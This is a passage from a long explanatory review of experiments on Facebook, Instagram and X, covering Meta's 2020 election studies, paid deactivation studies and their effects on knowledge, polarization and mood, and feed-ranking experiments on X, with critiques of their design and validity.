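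In the experiments on reshared posts and like-minded sources, everyone had an algorithmic feed, so the emergency measures affected both the treatment and control groups. The comparisons remain fair, but the treatments may have been weaker than usual. Removing reshares filters out less misinformation if the company has already slowed the most viral falsehoods. News knowledge fell in the reshare experiment, and it might have fallen less in a year without emergency measures, when reshares might have carried more false stories.

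So the null results describe Facebook in an emergency. The letter contains no evidence that an ordinary Facebook would have produced different ones.

### Only one side pre-registers

The researchers pre-registered the experiment, but Meta didn't have to record the changes it made to the algorithm during the study. Bagchi and colleagues note that the exact timing and effects of most of the measures are still not public. They warn that a company that knew outsiders were studying it could improve its algorithm for the study. They offer no evidence that Meta did this, and the disputed election gave the company another obvious reason to act.

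Meta refused its academic partners' request for details, saying that bad actors might exploit the information and make the measures less effective in future. That is a fair reason to keep some details from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold dates from researchers who had already agreed to confidentiality reviews. Without the details, the researchers could not separate the effects of the measures. "We can't really say which one of them mattered," David Lazer told Northeastern University. A dated log of changes would have helped them, and would also help outsiders test an AI model that its developer keeps updating.

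Bagchi and colleagues could make their estimate only because Meta had released the data on links. When they published, Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022.

### Do the findings expire?

The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the problem goes well beyond 2020. Scientists usually check whether a result holds elsewhere by repeating the study. Nobody can repeat the Meta experiments, he says, because the platforms they tested no longer exist. Instagram, for example, moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021 to compete with TikTok. Without repetition, researchers have no rigorous way to apply a 2020 result to the present, however carefully they obtained it. Munger calls this a lack of "temporal validity". He admires the experiments but objects to the researchers' claim that one of the experiments can "constrain the discussion"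 of social media and democracy.

This mistake is easy to make, and Munger made it himself in an earlier essay. He took the chronological-feed experiment to show that "The Algorithm" reduces political content and content from untrustworthy sources, as if this were a lasting property of the system.

Talaga and colleagues counted 399 policy announcements by Facebook between January 2016 and February 2025, about one every eight days. They also tracked reactions, such as likes, to posts from 40 US news organisations. Between 2021 and 2024, when Meta was deliberately showing people less news and politics, reactions per post fell by about 78%. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, including Walmart's and the NFL's, rose over the same period, which suggests that people had not simply lost interest in Facebook. After Meta reversed the policy in January 2025, reactions to news recovered somewhat, especially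 for low-quality outlets. Reactions are only an indirect measure of how often people saw the posts, but the fall in reactions to news was much larger than the effects that Guess and colleagues measured.

Munger (2024) concludes from this, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, that governments should regulate platforms without waiting for studies to settle their effects. Ignorance of the effects may justify making companies disclose more, but it isn't by itself a basis for a regulator to decide which feed would be better for people.

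Munger's argument applies most strongly to figures for what the algorithm shows people, because these go out of date fastest. In 2020, switching users to the chronological feed raised the share of political content they saw by 15%. In 2023, when the algorithm was showing less political content, the same switch would probably have raised it by far more.

Some findings hold only under a particular rule or design. González-Bailón and colleagues attribute the person-to-person spread of misinformation to the lack of penalties for individual users. Facebook extended its penalties to users in 2021, and the researchers suggest checking whether the pattern then disappeared. Similarly, the evidence that like-minded content comes mainly from whom people follow depends on the design of Facebook's feed in 2020. Apart from ads, that feed could show only posts from friends, groups and pages that a user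 was connected to. A feed that includes strangers' posts, as X's does, gives the algorithm much more influence over how much like-minded content users see.

The finding that people spend less time with a chronological feed should last longer, at least in direction. Companies train their ranking models to predict what will hold people's attention, and as long as they do, removing the ranking should reduce use.

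Findings about how people react to a given change in what they see depend least on the algorithm. If cutting like-minded posts by a third for three months barely changed people's politics in 2020, a new ranking formula is no reason to expect the same cut to have a larger effect. However, people who are less sure of their views than Americans were in late 2020 could respond differently to the same feed.

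## What happens when people are paid to leave Facebook or Instagram?

In 2018 and 2020, researchers paid large groups of Americans to leave Facebook for several weeks before an election. Both times, the people who left knew less about the news and felt slightly better. In 2018 they also became less polarized, but in 2020 the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

These deactivation studies take away the whole product, including the feed algorithm, the posts it ranks, the groups and the ads, so they cannot show which part caused an effect. But leaving is a much bigger change than a new ranking, so they help test whether the feed experiments found little effect on attitudes only because their changes were too weak.

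### Four weeks off Facebook in 2018

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited participants through Facebook ads that did not mention the study's purpose. They checked public profile pages to see whether people had left, so they needed no data from the company.

Each participant first named the smallest payment they would accept to stay off Facebook for four weeks. The researchers then revealed a randomly assigned offer, which was $102 for about a third of people and nothing for almost everyone else. Anyone whose price was below the offer received the full offer, which removed the incentive to name a false price. Among people who had asked for less than $102, the researchers compared the 580 who were offered $102 with the 1,081 who were offered nothing. Everyone, including the comparison group, had to leave Facebook for at least 24 hours.

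People who left Facebook spent eight fewer minutes a day on news, a drop of 15%, and their score on an index of news knowledge fell by 0.19 standard deviations. On a ten-question quiz, the comparison group scored 7.26, and leaving Facebook lowered the score by 0.14. Leaving did not detectably change how well people recognised fake stories.

An index of political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Among people who left, the average Democrat and the average Republican were about 8% closer on policy issues than in the comparison group. The index combined attitudes with a measure of how often people saw news that helped them understand their own party's view rather than the other's. That measure changed the most, and without it the effect on the rest of the index was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

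Well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations among people who left. The improvement appeared when they looked back over the previous four weeks, but not clearly in their replies to text messages about how they felt at that moment. About 80% of those who left said it had been good for them, but after four weeks away, people still wanted substantial payments to stay off longer.

The study also changed later habits. A month after it ended, people who had left reported using the Facebook app for 12 minutes less per day than the comparison group, a 23% reduction. Many of them were estimating from memory. Among iPhone users who read the figure from their phone's settings, the reduction was only 8% and not statistically significant. The profile checks are better evidence of a lasting effect. Nine weeks after the experiment, 5% of those who had left still had deactivated accounts, compared with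 2.5% of the comparison group.

### Six weeks against one in 2020

The 2020 study was part of the partnership between academics and Meta. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They randomly chose 27% to receive $150 for staying off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 for staying off for the first week only.

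The comparison group also deactivated their accounts, for a week, so the two groups differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they were paid. If only one group had deactivated, its members might have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly, or dropped out of the study at a different rate.

The study therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks, from 30 September to 3 November. Any effect of the first week that lasted until the final survey was present in both groups and cancels out. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of staying away from any effect of the extra $125.

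On a typical day in those five weeks, 15–20% of the people paid to stay away used the platform anyway, compared with about 90% of the comparison group. The main results are therefore estimates for people who left because of the payment, not intention-to-treat effects. The researchers in effect divided the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in use that the payment caused. That difference in use was about 0.87 on Facebook and 0.89 on Instagram, where 1 would mean that everyone paid to leave had stayed off completely.

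Participants were a small and unusual group, about 0.2% of the Facebook users whom Meta invited and 0.6% of the Instagram users. The researchers weighted the results, as in the feed experiments, but the sample left out anyone who refused to leave for the money offered, so the results may not apply to the people most attached to the platforms.

### Politics

The table gives the effects of leaving, with 95% confidence intervals where Allcott and colleagues report them. A negative number means a reduction.

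| Outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political knowledge | −0.033 SD (−0.069 to 0.003) | About 0.01 SD (−0.028 to 0.050) |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 SD (−0.062 to −0.000) | −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Issue polarization | Effects beyond ±0.04 SD excluded | Effects beyond ±0.04 SD excluded |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | Effects beyond ±0.04 SD excluded | Effects beyond ±0.04 SD excluded |
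| Political participation | −0.167 SD | −0.090 SD |
| Turnout | Effects beyond about ±1.6 percentage points excluded | Effects beyond about ±1.6 percentage points excluded |
| Net votes for Trump (scale from −1 to 1) | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.005) | About 0.01 (−0.012 to 0.034) |

Only the reductions in participation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They came mainly from people posting less about politics and signing fewer online petitions, which is unsurprising because they had lost a place to do both.

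The small effect of leaving Facebook on knowledge combines two changes in opposite directions. People who left became 0.098 SD worse at telling which recent news events had happened. This matches the 2018 result and the fall in news knowledge when Facebook removed reshared posts. Those who left also seemed to become slightly better at rejecting false stories, such as the claim that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots, but the 0.042 SD improvement was not significant after correction. Using Facebook probably increases people's knowledge of the news, and it may also make them more likely to believe false stories.

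Allcott and colleagues describe the effects on polarization as precisely estimated and close to zero. For affective polarization, the estimated effect equals about a year and a half of change at the national trend, and the confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to 0.06 SD, or three years of change. As in the experiment on like-minded sources, the data rule out a large short-term effect but not one as small as Stray and colleagues measured.

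The most disputed result is the fall in self-reported votes for Donald Trump among people who left Facebook. On the vote scale from the advertising experiment, which runs from −1 (Biden) to 1 (Trump), a drop of 0.026 would result if 1.3% of users switched from Trump to Biden, or if 2.6% stayed home instead of voting for Trump. The paper applies these percentages to Trump voters, but the arithmetic works only if they refer to all users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite this result as a 2.6% drop. It narrowly missed the pre-registered threshold after correction.

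An effect of that size could decide a close election, so it deserves another test. The 2018 study offers some evidence for it. Leaving Facebook that year also seemed to reduce support for Republican candidates for Congress, though again not quite significantly. But opinions of Trump barely moved in 2020. The small fall in his favourability would predict a drop of only about 0.008 in the vote measure, based on how closely opinions and votes went together in the comparison group. That is less than a third of the estimated 0.026, so the true effect, if there is one, is probably smaller than the estimate.

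### Mood

In the same surveys, people reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, combined the answers into an index, which improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram.

The team had planned to correct this result for all 61 of the study's main and secondary outcomes, most of them political. According to the 2025 working paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, the Facebook effect easily passed the corrected test. The Instagram effect had a 1.6% probability of arising by chance if leaving made no difference, but correction raised the figure to 13.9%, well above the 5% threshold. A reader interested only in Instagram and mood could reasonably use the uncorrected number, and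 the researchers report both.

Leaving Facebook and leaving Instagram could easily have the same size of effect on mood. The reported figures imply intervals of roughly 0.03 to 0.09 SD for Facebook and 0.01 to 0.07 SD for Instagram, which overlap heavily. They don't justify concluding that Facebook is bad for mood and Instagram is not.

The published abstract suggests that women under 25 account for the Instagram effect and people over 35 for the Facebook effect. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group defined by age and sex. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and did not correct for the number of groups they examined. The difference among the four Instagram groups also fell just short of statistical significance. The finding fits public concern about Instagram and young women, but it needs a new experiment designed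 to test it.

The researchers offer several ways to judge the size of the effects:

- Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th to the 52nd percentile of the mood index.
- Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".
- The effects are 22% (Facebook) and 15% (Instagram) as large as the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The working paper's text prints these percentages the wrong way round.
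- Young adults' scores on a similar index worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. For people aged 18 to 24, the effect of leaving Instagram is about 17% as large.

Felton (2026) points out that a person who quits a platform while her friends keep using it has not undone its mass adoption, so the last comparison does not mean that Instagram caused 17% of the decline.

Critics disagree about whether the result shows any harm. In Reason (2025), the psychologist Christopher Ferguson objects that the questions "are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety" and that the weeks before an election reveal little about ordinary use. Both objections are fair. The three questions come from a long-running European survey and give consistent answers, but they do not diagnose illness. People in the comparison group felt worse around the election than they had in September, so a break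 may have relieved more distress than it usually would. Ferguson also contends that the study found no reliable evidence of better mental health. That is too strong for Facebook, where the small improvement in mood remained statistically significant after correction for 61 outcomes.

In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) list experiments in reducing social media use as one of seven kinds of evidence of harm. The 2018 and 2020 studies support their case about adolescents only indirectly, because every participant was an adult.

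Other experiments are consistent with a small benefit. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help* describes a deactivation study during the 2022 French presidential election. Across this study and earlier published ones, deactivation improved well-being by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. That average excludes a deactivation study that Meta ran but did not publish.

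Merely asking people to cut down appears to do less. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* (2026) describes three experiments with 644 iPhone users under 30. Researchers asked some of them to limit social media, generally to 30 minutes a day, for three weeks. Only about 10% of those with a time limit kept to it, and the groups with limits felt no better than the others. Because so few complied, the experiments are a fair test of asking people to cut down, but a poor test of what using social media less would do.

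### Where the time went

People who leave Facebook spend that time on something else, so the effect of leaving includes the effect of the new activity. In 2018, participants reported spending less time on other online activities and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. This suggested that Facebook might harm well-being by keeping people apart.

In 2020, researchers could check how people used the freed time because some participants let software on their phones record which apps they used. Allcott and colleagues analysed usable records from 29% of the Facebook sample and 25% of the Instagram sample. People who left Facebook used its app for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes, because about three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps. People who left Instagram gained 20 minutes a day and, as far as the researchers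 could detect, spent all of it on other apps.

The mood results therefore show what happens when people replace Facebook or Instagram mostly with Twitter, TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other apps, not what happens when they put down their phones. Leaving Instagram didn't give people more time offline, so if it improved their mood, the likely explanation is that Instagram is less pleasant than whatever replaced it.

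The 2018 participants may have misreported how they spent their time, but the studies also differed in ways that could have affected behaviour. In 2018, logging into another app with a Facebook account reactivated that account. The researchers warned participants about this, so some may have avoided other apps. In 2020, participants could use their Facebook login elsewhere without ending their break. The pandemic may also have left the 2020 participants with less to do offline.

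### Correlations compared with experiments

Most research on social media and well-being examines whether heavy users feel worse than light users, or whether people feel worse when they use it more. A deactivation study can test these methods against an experimental result for the same people.

The 2018 team also correlated people's self-reported Facebook use with their well-being. The correlation suggested that Facebook lowered well-being by about 0.23 SD, more than twice the 0.09 SD that the experiment found. The gap could arise because unhappy people use Facebook more, or because a third factor, such as low income, leads to both heavy use and unhappiness.

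The much larger 2020 study suggests that researchers can't correct correlations by assuming they always exaggerate the harm to the same degree. Allcott and colleagues compared heavy users with light users, and the same people at different times, and found that both methods gave answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions. Some had the wrong sign, making a harmful effect look beneficial or the reverse.

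Better usage records alone would not remove this error, but researchers can also address it without running an experiment. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005, and estimated that its arrival lowered students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Which college got Facebook first did not depend on each student's mood, so this comparison avoids the main problem with comparing heavy and light users. Outsiders with good records could look for similar differences in timing.

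### Why did polarization fall in 2018 but not in 2020?

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures. The 0.16 SD fall in 2018 was in a broad index that included what news people saw. On affective polarization alone, the estimates are compatible, with reductions of 0.06 SD in 2018 and 0.03 SD in 2020, neither statistically significant.

The studies do conflict on issue polarization. It fell by 0.10 SD in 2018, but in 2020 the confidence interval excluded any change larger than 0.04 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people hear so much about politics elsewhere during a presidential election that leaving Facebook changes little. They also suggest that the results may differ because the two surveys asked about different issues, and opinions on some may be easier to change than on others.

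A third possibility is that movements in opposite directions offset each other in the 2020 average. In 2018, people who left Facebook moved towards the centre whichever party they supported. In 2020, issue polarization rose among strong Democrats who left and appeared to fall among strong Republicans who left, though the fall was not statistically significant. This would happen if leaving Facebook moved both groups towards Democratic positions, which would also fit the lower Trump vote.

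Chance may also explain some of the gap. The 2018 study was less than a tenth the size of the 2020 Facebook experiment, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size. The length of the break probably doesn't explain the gap, because the 2020 participants stayed away longer. The two studies cannot show which of the other explanations is right, because the election, the survey questions and Facebook itself all changed between them.

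### An experiment in 23 countries

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, plan to have people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks. They expect more than 8,000 participants and will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes towards other groups, and well-being. They will also test whether the effects depend on a country's income, inequality and level of democracy.

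The journal *Nature* reviewed the methods and provisionally accepted the paper before the main data collection, which was due to run throughout 2026. Reviewers will later check whether the team followed its plan, not how striking the results are, so a null result is less likely to go unpublished. The team has run pilots with 894 people in three countries but is withholding the findings so that academics and members of the public can try to predict the outcome. No results from the full experiment had appeared by early December 2026.

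The experiment should be better at estimating a worldwide average than at describing any one country. With 8,000 people split evenly into two groups, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the Facebook effect on mood in 2020. Within one country, with around 350 people, the effect would have to be about 0.3 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. Adjusting for the answers people gave before the experiment would make smaller effects detectable in both cases, but an apparent difference between two countries could still easily be noise.

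## Why did experiments on X find effects that Meta's did not?

The effects on X came from changes that the Meta team did not test. When Gauthier and colleagues moved people from X's algorithmic feed to its chronological one, as the Meta team had done on Facebook and Instagram, they too detected no change in political attitudes. Opinions shifted when they moved people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. Piccardi and colleagues kept X's ranking but moved hostile political posts up or down within it, which changed how warmly people felt towards the other party.

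### Switching the algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between the chronological "Following" tab and the algorithmic "For You" tab, which also included posts from accounts they did not follow. For Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the polling firm YouGov recruited members of its US panel who used X at least several times a month. It asked which tab they normally used and randomly assigned each person to one of the two. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned tab and returning for a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 who completed the first survey, 4,965 returned.

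About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithm, which is X's default, so the random assignment created two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 moved to the algorithm and 626 stayed on the chronological feed. Comparing these two groups gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithm, 1,841 moved to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed on the algorithm, which gives the effect of switching it off.

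The second survey asked which policy issues people considered most important, what they thought of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and how they saw the war in Ukraine. The researchers combined the answers into one index of political attitudes. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.02 SD in the same direction, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither change detectably affected party identification or affective polarization.

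The averages for single questions show the pattern more concretely:

| Answer after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Moved to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime (score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
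| Negative towards Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with opinions close to those of its existing users, and people who switched away from it kept the opinions they had. This would happen if the algorithm shifted opinions within weeks and the shift lasted. But people who choose different feeds may also hold different opinions for other reasons, so the match could be a coincidence.

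The movement came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the four researchers, says in *Social Networks*, an interview with T-invariant, that this fits earlier research on persuasion, which found that it mostly works on people who are already in doubt.

### From the feed to the accounts people follow

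Gauthier and colleagues think the shift lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Their evidence has three parts.

The browser extension, which 784 participants ran at the start and 599 at the end, recorded what each tab showed. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had larger shares of posts from political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%), conservative posts (17.1% compared with 14.6%) and liberal posts (33.0% compared with 32.0%). It still contained nearly twice as much liberal content as conservative. Its posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

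The researchers also collected the lists of accounts followed by the 2,387 participants who shared their usernames. People who had moved to the algorithmic feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than people who had stayed on the chronological feed (interval 0.5 to 7.0), and the increase was clearest for conservative activists. The algorithm gave liberal activists a similar boost, but people did not follow more of them. Zhuravskaya takes this as an indirect sign that conservative posts were more engaging. Alternatively, people who liked liberal activists may already have been following them.

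The chronological tab shows only posts from followed accounts, so it shows how the new follows changed a feed. At the end of the study, the extension recorded this tab even for people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm. Their share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points, or 60%, higher than that of people who had stayed on the chronological feed, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. Anyone returning to the chronological feed would therefore have kept seeing much of what the algorithm had led them to.

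That estimate is rough, with an interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points. The comparison involves only about 150 people if a quarter of the 599 who ran the extension at the end had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample. The researchers also didn't randomly assign anyone to follow particular accounts, so they can't show that the new follows, rather than the seven weeks of algorithmic posts, changed people's opinions.

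### Would this explain Meta's null results?

The Meta team switched the algorithm off for people who may have used it for years. If it had already shaped which pages and groups they followed, a chronological feed would have kept showing them posts from those sources. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this is why the Meta team detected no political effect, and their own null result from switching X's algorithm off is consistent with this explanation. They add that leaving a platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, which might be why deactivation studies have found some signs of political effects.

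The explanation fits Facebook less well than X, because Facebook's feed in 2020 did not insert strangers' posts as X's "For You" feed does. People could still have found new sources through Facebook's group recommendations or friends' reshares of posts from unfamiliar pages, but no experiment has shown that this happened often enough to change their politics.

The two teams also looked for different kinds of change. Meta's academic partners expected the chronological feed to affect polarization, but on X opinions moved in one political direction. If Facebook's algorithm had moved everyone slightly to the right, the changes among Republicans and Democrats could have cancelled out in average issue polarization, as may have happened in the 2020 deactivation study.

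Both teams tested whether switching from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one reduces affective polarization, and neither detected an effect.

### How secure is the difference between on and off?

One significant result and one null result do not by themselves show that two effects differ. Gauthier and colleagues tested whether the effects were equal and opposite, and report the result in the supplement. The main figures allow a rough version of the same test. If switching off reversed switching on, the two effects on the attitude index would add up to about zero, but they add up to 0.14 SD, with a standard error of about 0.05. A sum that far from zero would arise by chance about four times in a thousand.

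The null result for switching off is also fairly precise. Its interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, so the data exclude a reversal even a third as large as the effect of switching on. The estimate for switching on comes from a smaller group and is much less certain, so the true effect could be well below 0.12 SD.

A bigger concern is whether the researchers planned to analyze the two groups separately. Hodler registered the experiment before it began, in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (2023). The public part of the registration describes one comparison, between everyone assigned to the algorithm and everyone assigned to the chronological feed, and does not mention people's starting feed. That comparison would have given an effect of only about 0.02 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the registration is private and may contain the split. But Philine Widmer,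 another of the researchers, says in Dolan's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team did not expect such one-sided effects.

Splitting the sample is reasonable because moving someone onto an algorithm is a different change from taking someone off it. The researchers recorded each person's starting feed before assigning a new one, so the comparison within each group is still fair. Still, a surprising result in a quarter of the sample needs to be replicated in a study whose stated purpose is to compare the two groups.

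Another difficulty is that people chose their starting feed. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. The results held when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits. But they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to reject the default feed and to react differently to it. People who were content with the default might therefore have shown no effect, even if the algorithm had been new to them.

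The paper describes the shift as an effect of "initial exposure", but many people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before, because it is the default. If exposure has a permanent effect, they should already have shown it. They may have used the algorithm only briefly, or before X changed it, but the experiment provides no way to check.

The study did not assign anyone to switch the algorithm on and then off again. T-invariant describes the opinion shift as irreversible and says that participants went on seeing activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed. The evidence that opinions persist comes from other people, who had used the algorithm for an unknown time and kept their views when they left it. A direct test would move chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks, move them back, and survey them again some months later.

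Compliance is a smaller worry, although the 85% rate is self-reported. Among those who ran the extension, 89% were on the right tab, but this was checked only once. Poor compliance usually makes an effect look smaller, so it is unlikely to have created the shift among people who switched on. It could have hidden a small effect of switching off, but to hide one of 0.12 SD, most people would have had to ignore the instruction.

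### A different platform, owner and year

Even an exact replication on X would not show that Facebook's algorithm had the same effect. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023, more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company and with no national election under way. Opinions about the Trump investigations, then in the news, may have been easier to change than opinions about the candidates in the last weeks of the 2020 campaign.

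X's algorithm also favoured conservative posts, and one that favoured liberal posts, or neither side, might have had a different effect. The researchers cannot say whether Musk, X's owner, wanted this tilt. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that a politically neutral system would produce the same pattern if conservative posts held people's attention longer, and that settling the question would require internal records of how the company changed the algorithm. The paper cites earlier research that found a rightward tilt on Twitter well before Musk bought it, which suggests that his preferences are not the whole explanation.

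In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the X and Meta results are complementary. In his view, the algorithm promotes the most engaging content, which on X in 2023 happened to be more conservative. The effect could therefore be in the opposite political direction in another country or at another time.

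### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) reranked the posts in X's "For You" feed rather than comparing X's two feeds. When a participant opened the "For You" tab, a browser extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A large language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile content, including support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased treatment of political facts. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server then sent back a reordered feed. The process took about three seconds in every group, so participants could not tell from the delay whether their feed had been altered.

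The same team's guide, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), explains that an extension can also rewrite posts or change the displayed like and share counts. Researchers can therefore test features that no platform offers.

The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. For the first three days, the researchers left every feed unchanged, and about a tenth of the posts people saw were hostile. For the remaining week, they ran two experiments at the same time. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than the comparison group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, and exposure rose by 23%.

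People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Each result only just passed the usual test of significance, but together they are more convincing because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. In answers to short questions that the extension placed in the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about as much when they saw more. The survey after the experiment showed no lasting change in emotions.

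The two changes in exposure differed greatly in size, but their effects on warmth were about the same. The hostile posts researchers added came from the participant's own side and may have had more influence than the mixture they removed. Both intervals are wide, so the true effects may instead differ in size.

Participants were also more political than most users. The researchers admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. The average participant's feed was about a third political. The feed of someone who mainly follows sport would contain few hostile posts to remove.

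Stray and colleagues have since tested whether extensions can reduce polarization over a longer period. Two of their five algorithms had statistically significant effects on their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, lowering the polarization index by 0.042 SD. The other added news from a politically varied set of reliable outlets and lowered it by 0.044 SD. Promoting constructive posts without demoting hostile ones had a smaller, nonsignificant effect, but the study could not establish that this was less effective than doing both.

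Their experiment is evidence that the effect does not depend on the novelty of a single week. But many people dropped out, with responses falling from 16,823 in the opening survey to 3,739 in the last one, just before the January 2025 inauguration. The researchers found no sign that people left some groups more than others, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but it covers unusually persistent volunteers.

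### Changing a ranking and removing one

The extension experiment on X and Meta's chronological-feed experiment estimate different things, so their results conflict less than some experts suggest. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, for example, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello says that the X study by Piccardi and colleagues "directly challenges" Meta's experiment.

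Piccardi and colleagues estimated the effect of showing people fewer or more hostile posts while changing little else about the feed. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook some of those changes may have offset each other. The experiment on like-minded sources was also broad, since it demoted non-political posts too. Targeting hostility may work better than targeting political agreement.

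The sizes of the effects don't clearly conflict either. Piccardi and colleagues equate their effect with three to three and a half years of the national rise in affective polarization. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than nearly five years of that rise.

An extension experiment shows that a ranking could polarize people. To conclude that X's own ranking does, researchers must also know whether it promotes hostile content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that, compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, and users said that these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

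Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm had no effect on affective polarization, although the findings above together suggest that it should increase it. The real algorithm may add too little hostility to matter over seven weeks, or the extra entertainment it provides may weaken the effect. People may also have reacted more strongly during the 2024 campaign than in the summer of 2023. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign users to X's ordinary ranking, to the same ranking without the hostile posts, or to a chronological feed, all over the same weeks.

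Stray and colleagues' algorithms slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X by about 0.3 minutes a day. X's existing ranking therefore held attention less well than it could have, at least for these desktop users, and switching to a less polarizing one would not necessarily reduce time on the site. Users may still be worse off, because they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the algorithm that added news and one that added posts challenging political stereotypes.

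### What independence cost and gained

Gauthier and colleagues did not need X's approval, so they could choose their own question and study the platform soon after a disputed change of ownership. They could also publish a result that was awkward for the company without first negotiating over data.

This made their results less precise. Their budget determined the sample size, and the comparison that produced the main finding had 1,206 people, about a twentieth of the number in Meta's chronological-feed experiment on Facebook. They had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of which tab they used, and they could not tell whether X changed its ranking during the seven weeks. Meta's academic partners had a similar problem with the emergency measures of 2020, so working with a company does not guarantee that researchers will know about such changes.

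If X removed the "Following" tab, outside researchers could not repeat the experiment. Browser extensions are more flexible, but of the 4,293 people who began Piccardi and colleagues' screening on one recruitment site, only about 1,750 managed to install the extension and open X. Many of the others were on phones or unsupported browsers.

Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues built their own app to reach people on phones, according to *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*. The app displayed participants' X feeds with some content removed. The researchers ran a 28-day experiment around the 2024 election and planned for 1,200 people to complete it. About half dropped out, more than the team had allowed for, and the researchers stopped recruiting after 1,214 had joined because the end of the election would change what people saw. Participants could also open the real X app at any time, and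 the researchers did not alter or record what they saw there.

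## Can short studies of individuals show the effects of years of mass use?

The studies described so far changed individuals' feeds, or paid individuals to leave a platform, for between a week and about six months. Much of the public debate is about what happened when nearly everyone joined these platforms and stayed for years.

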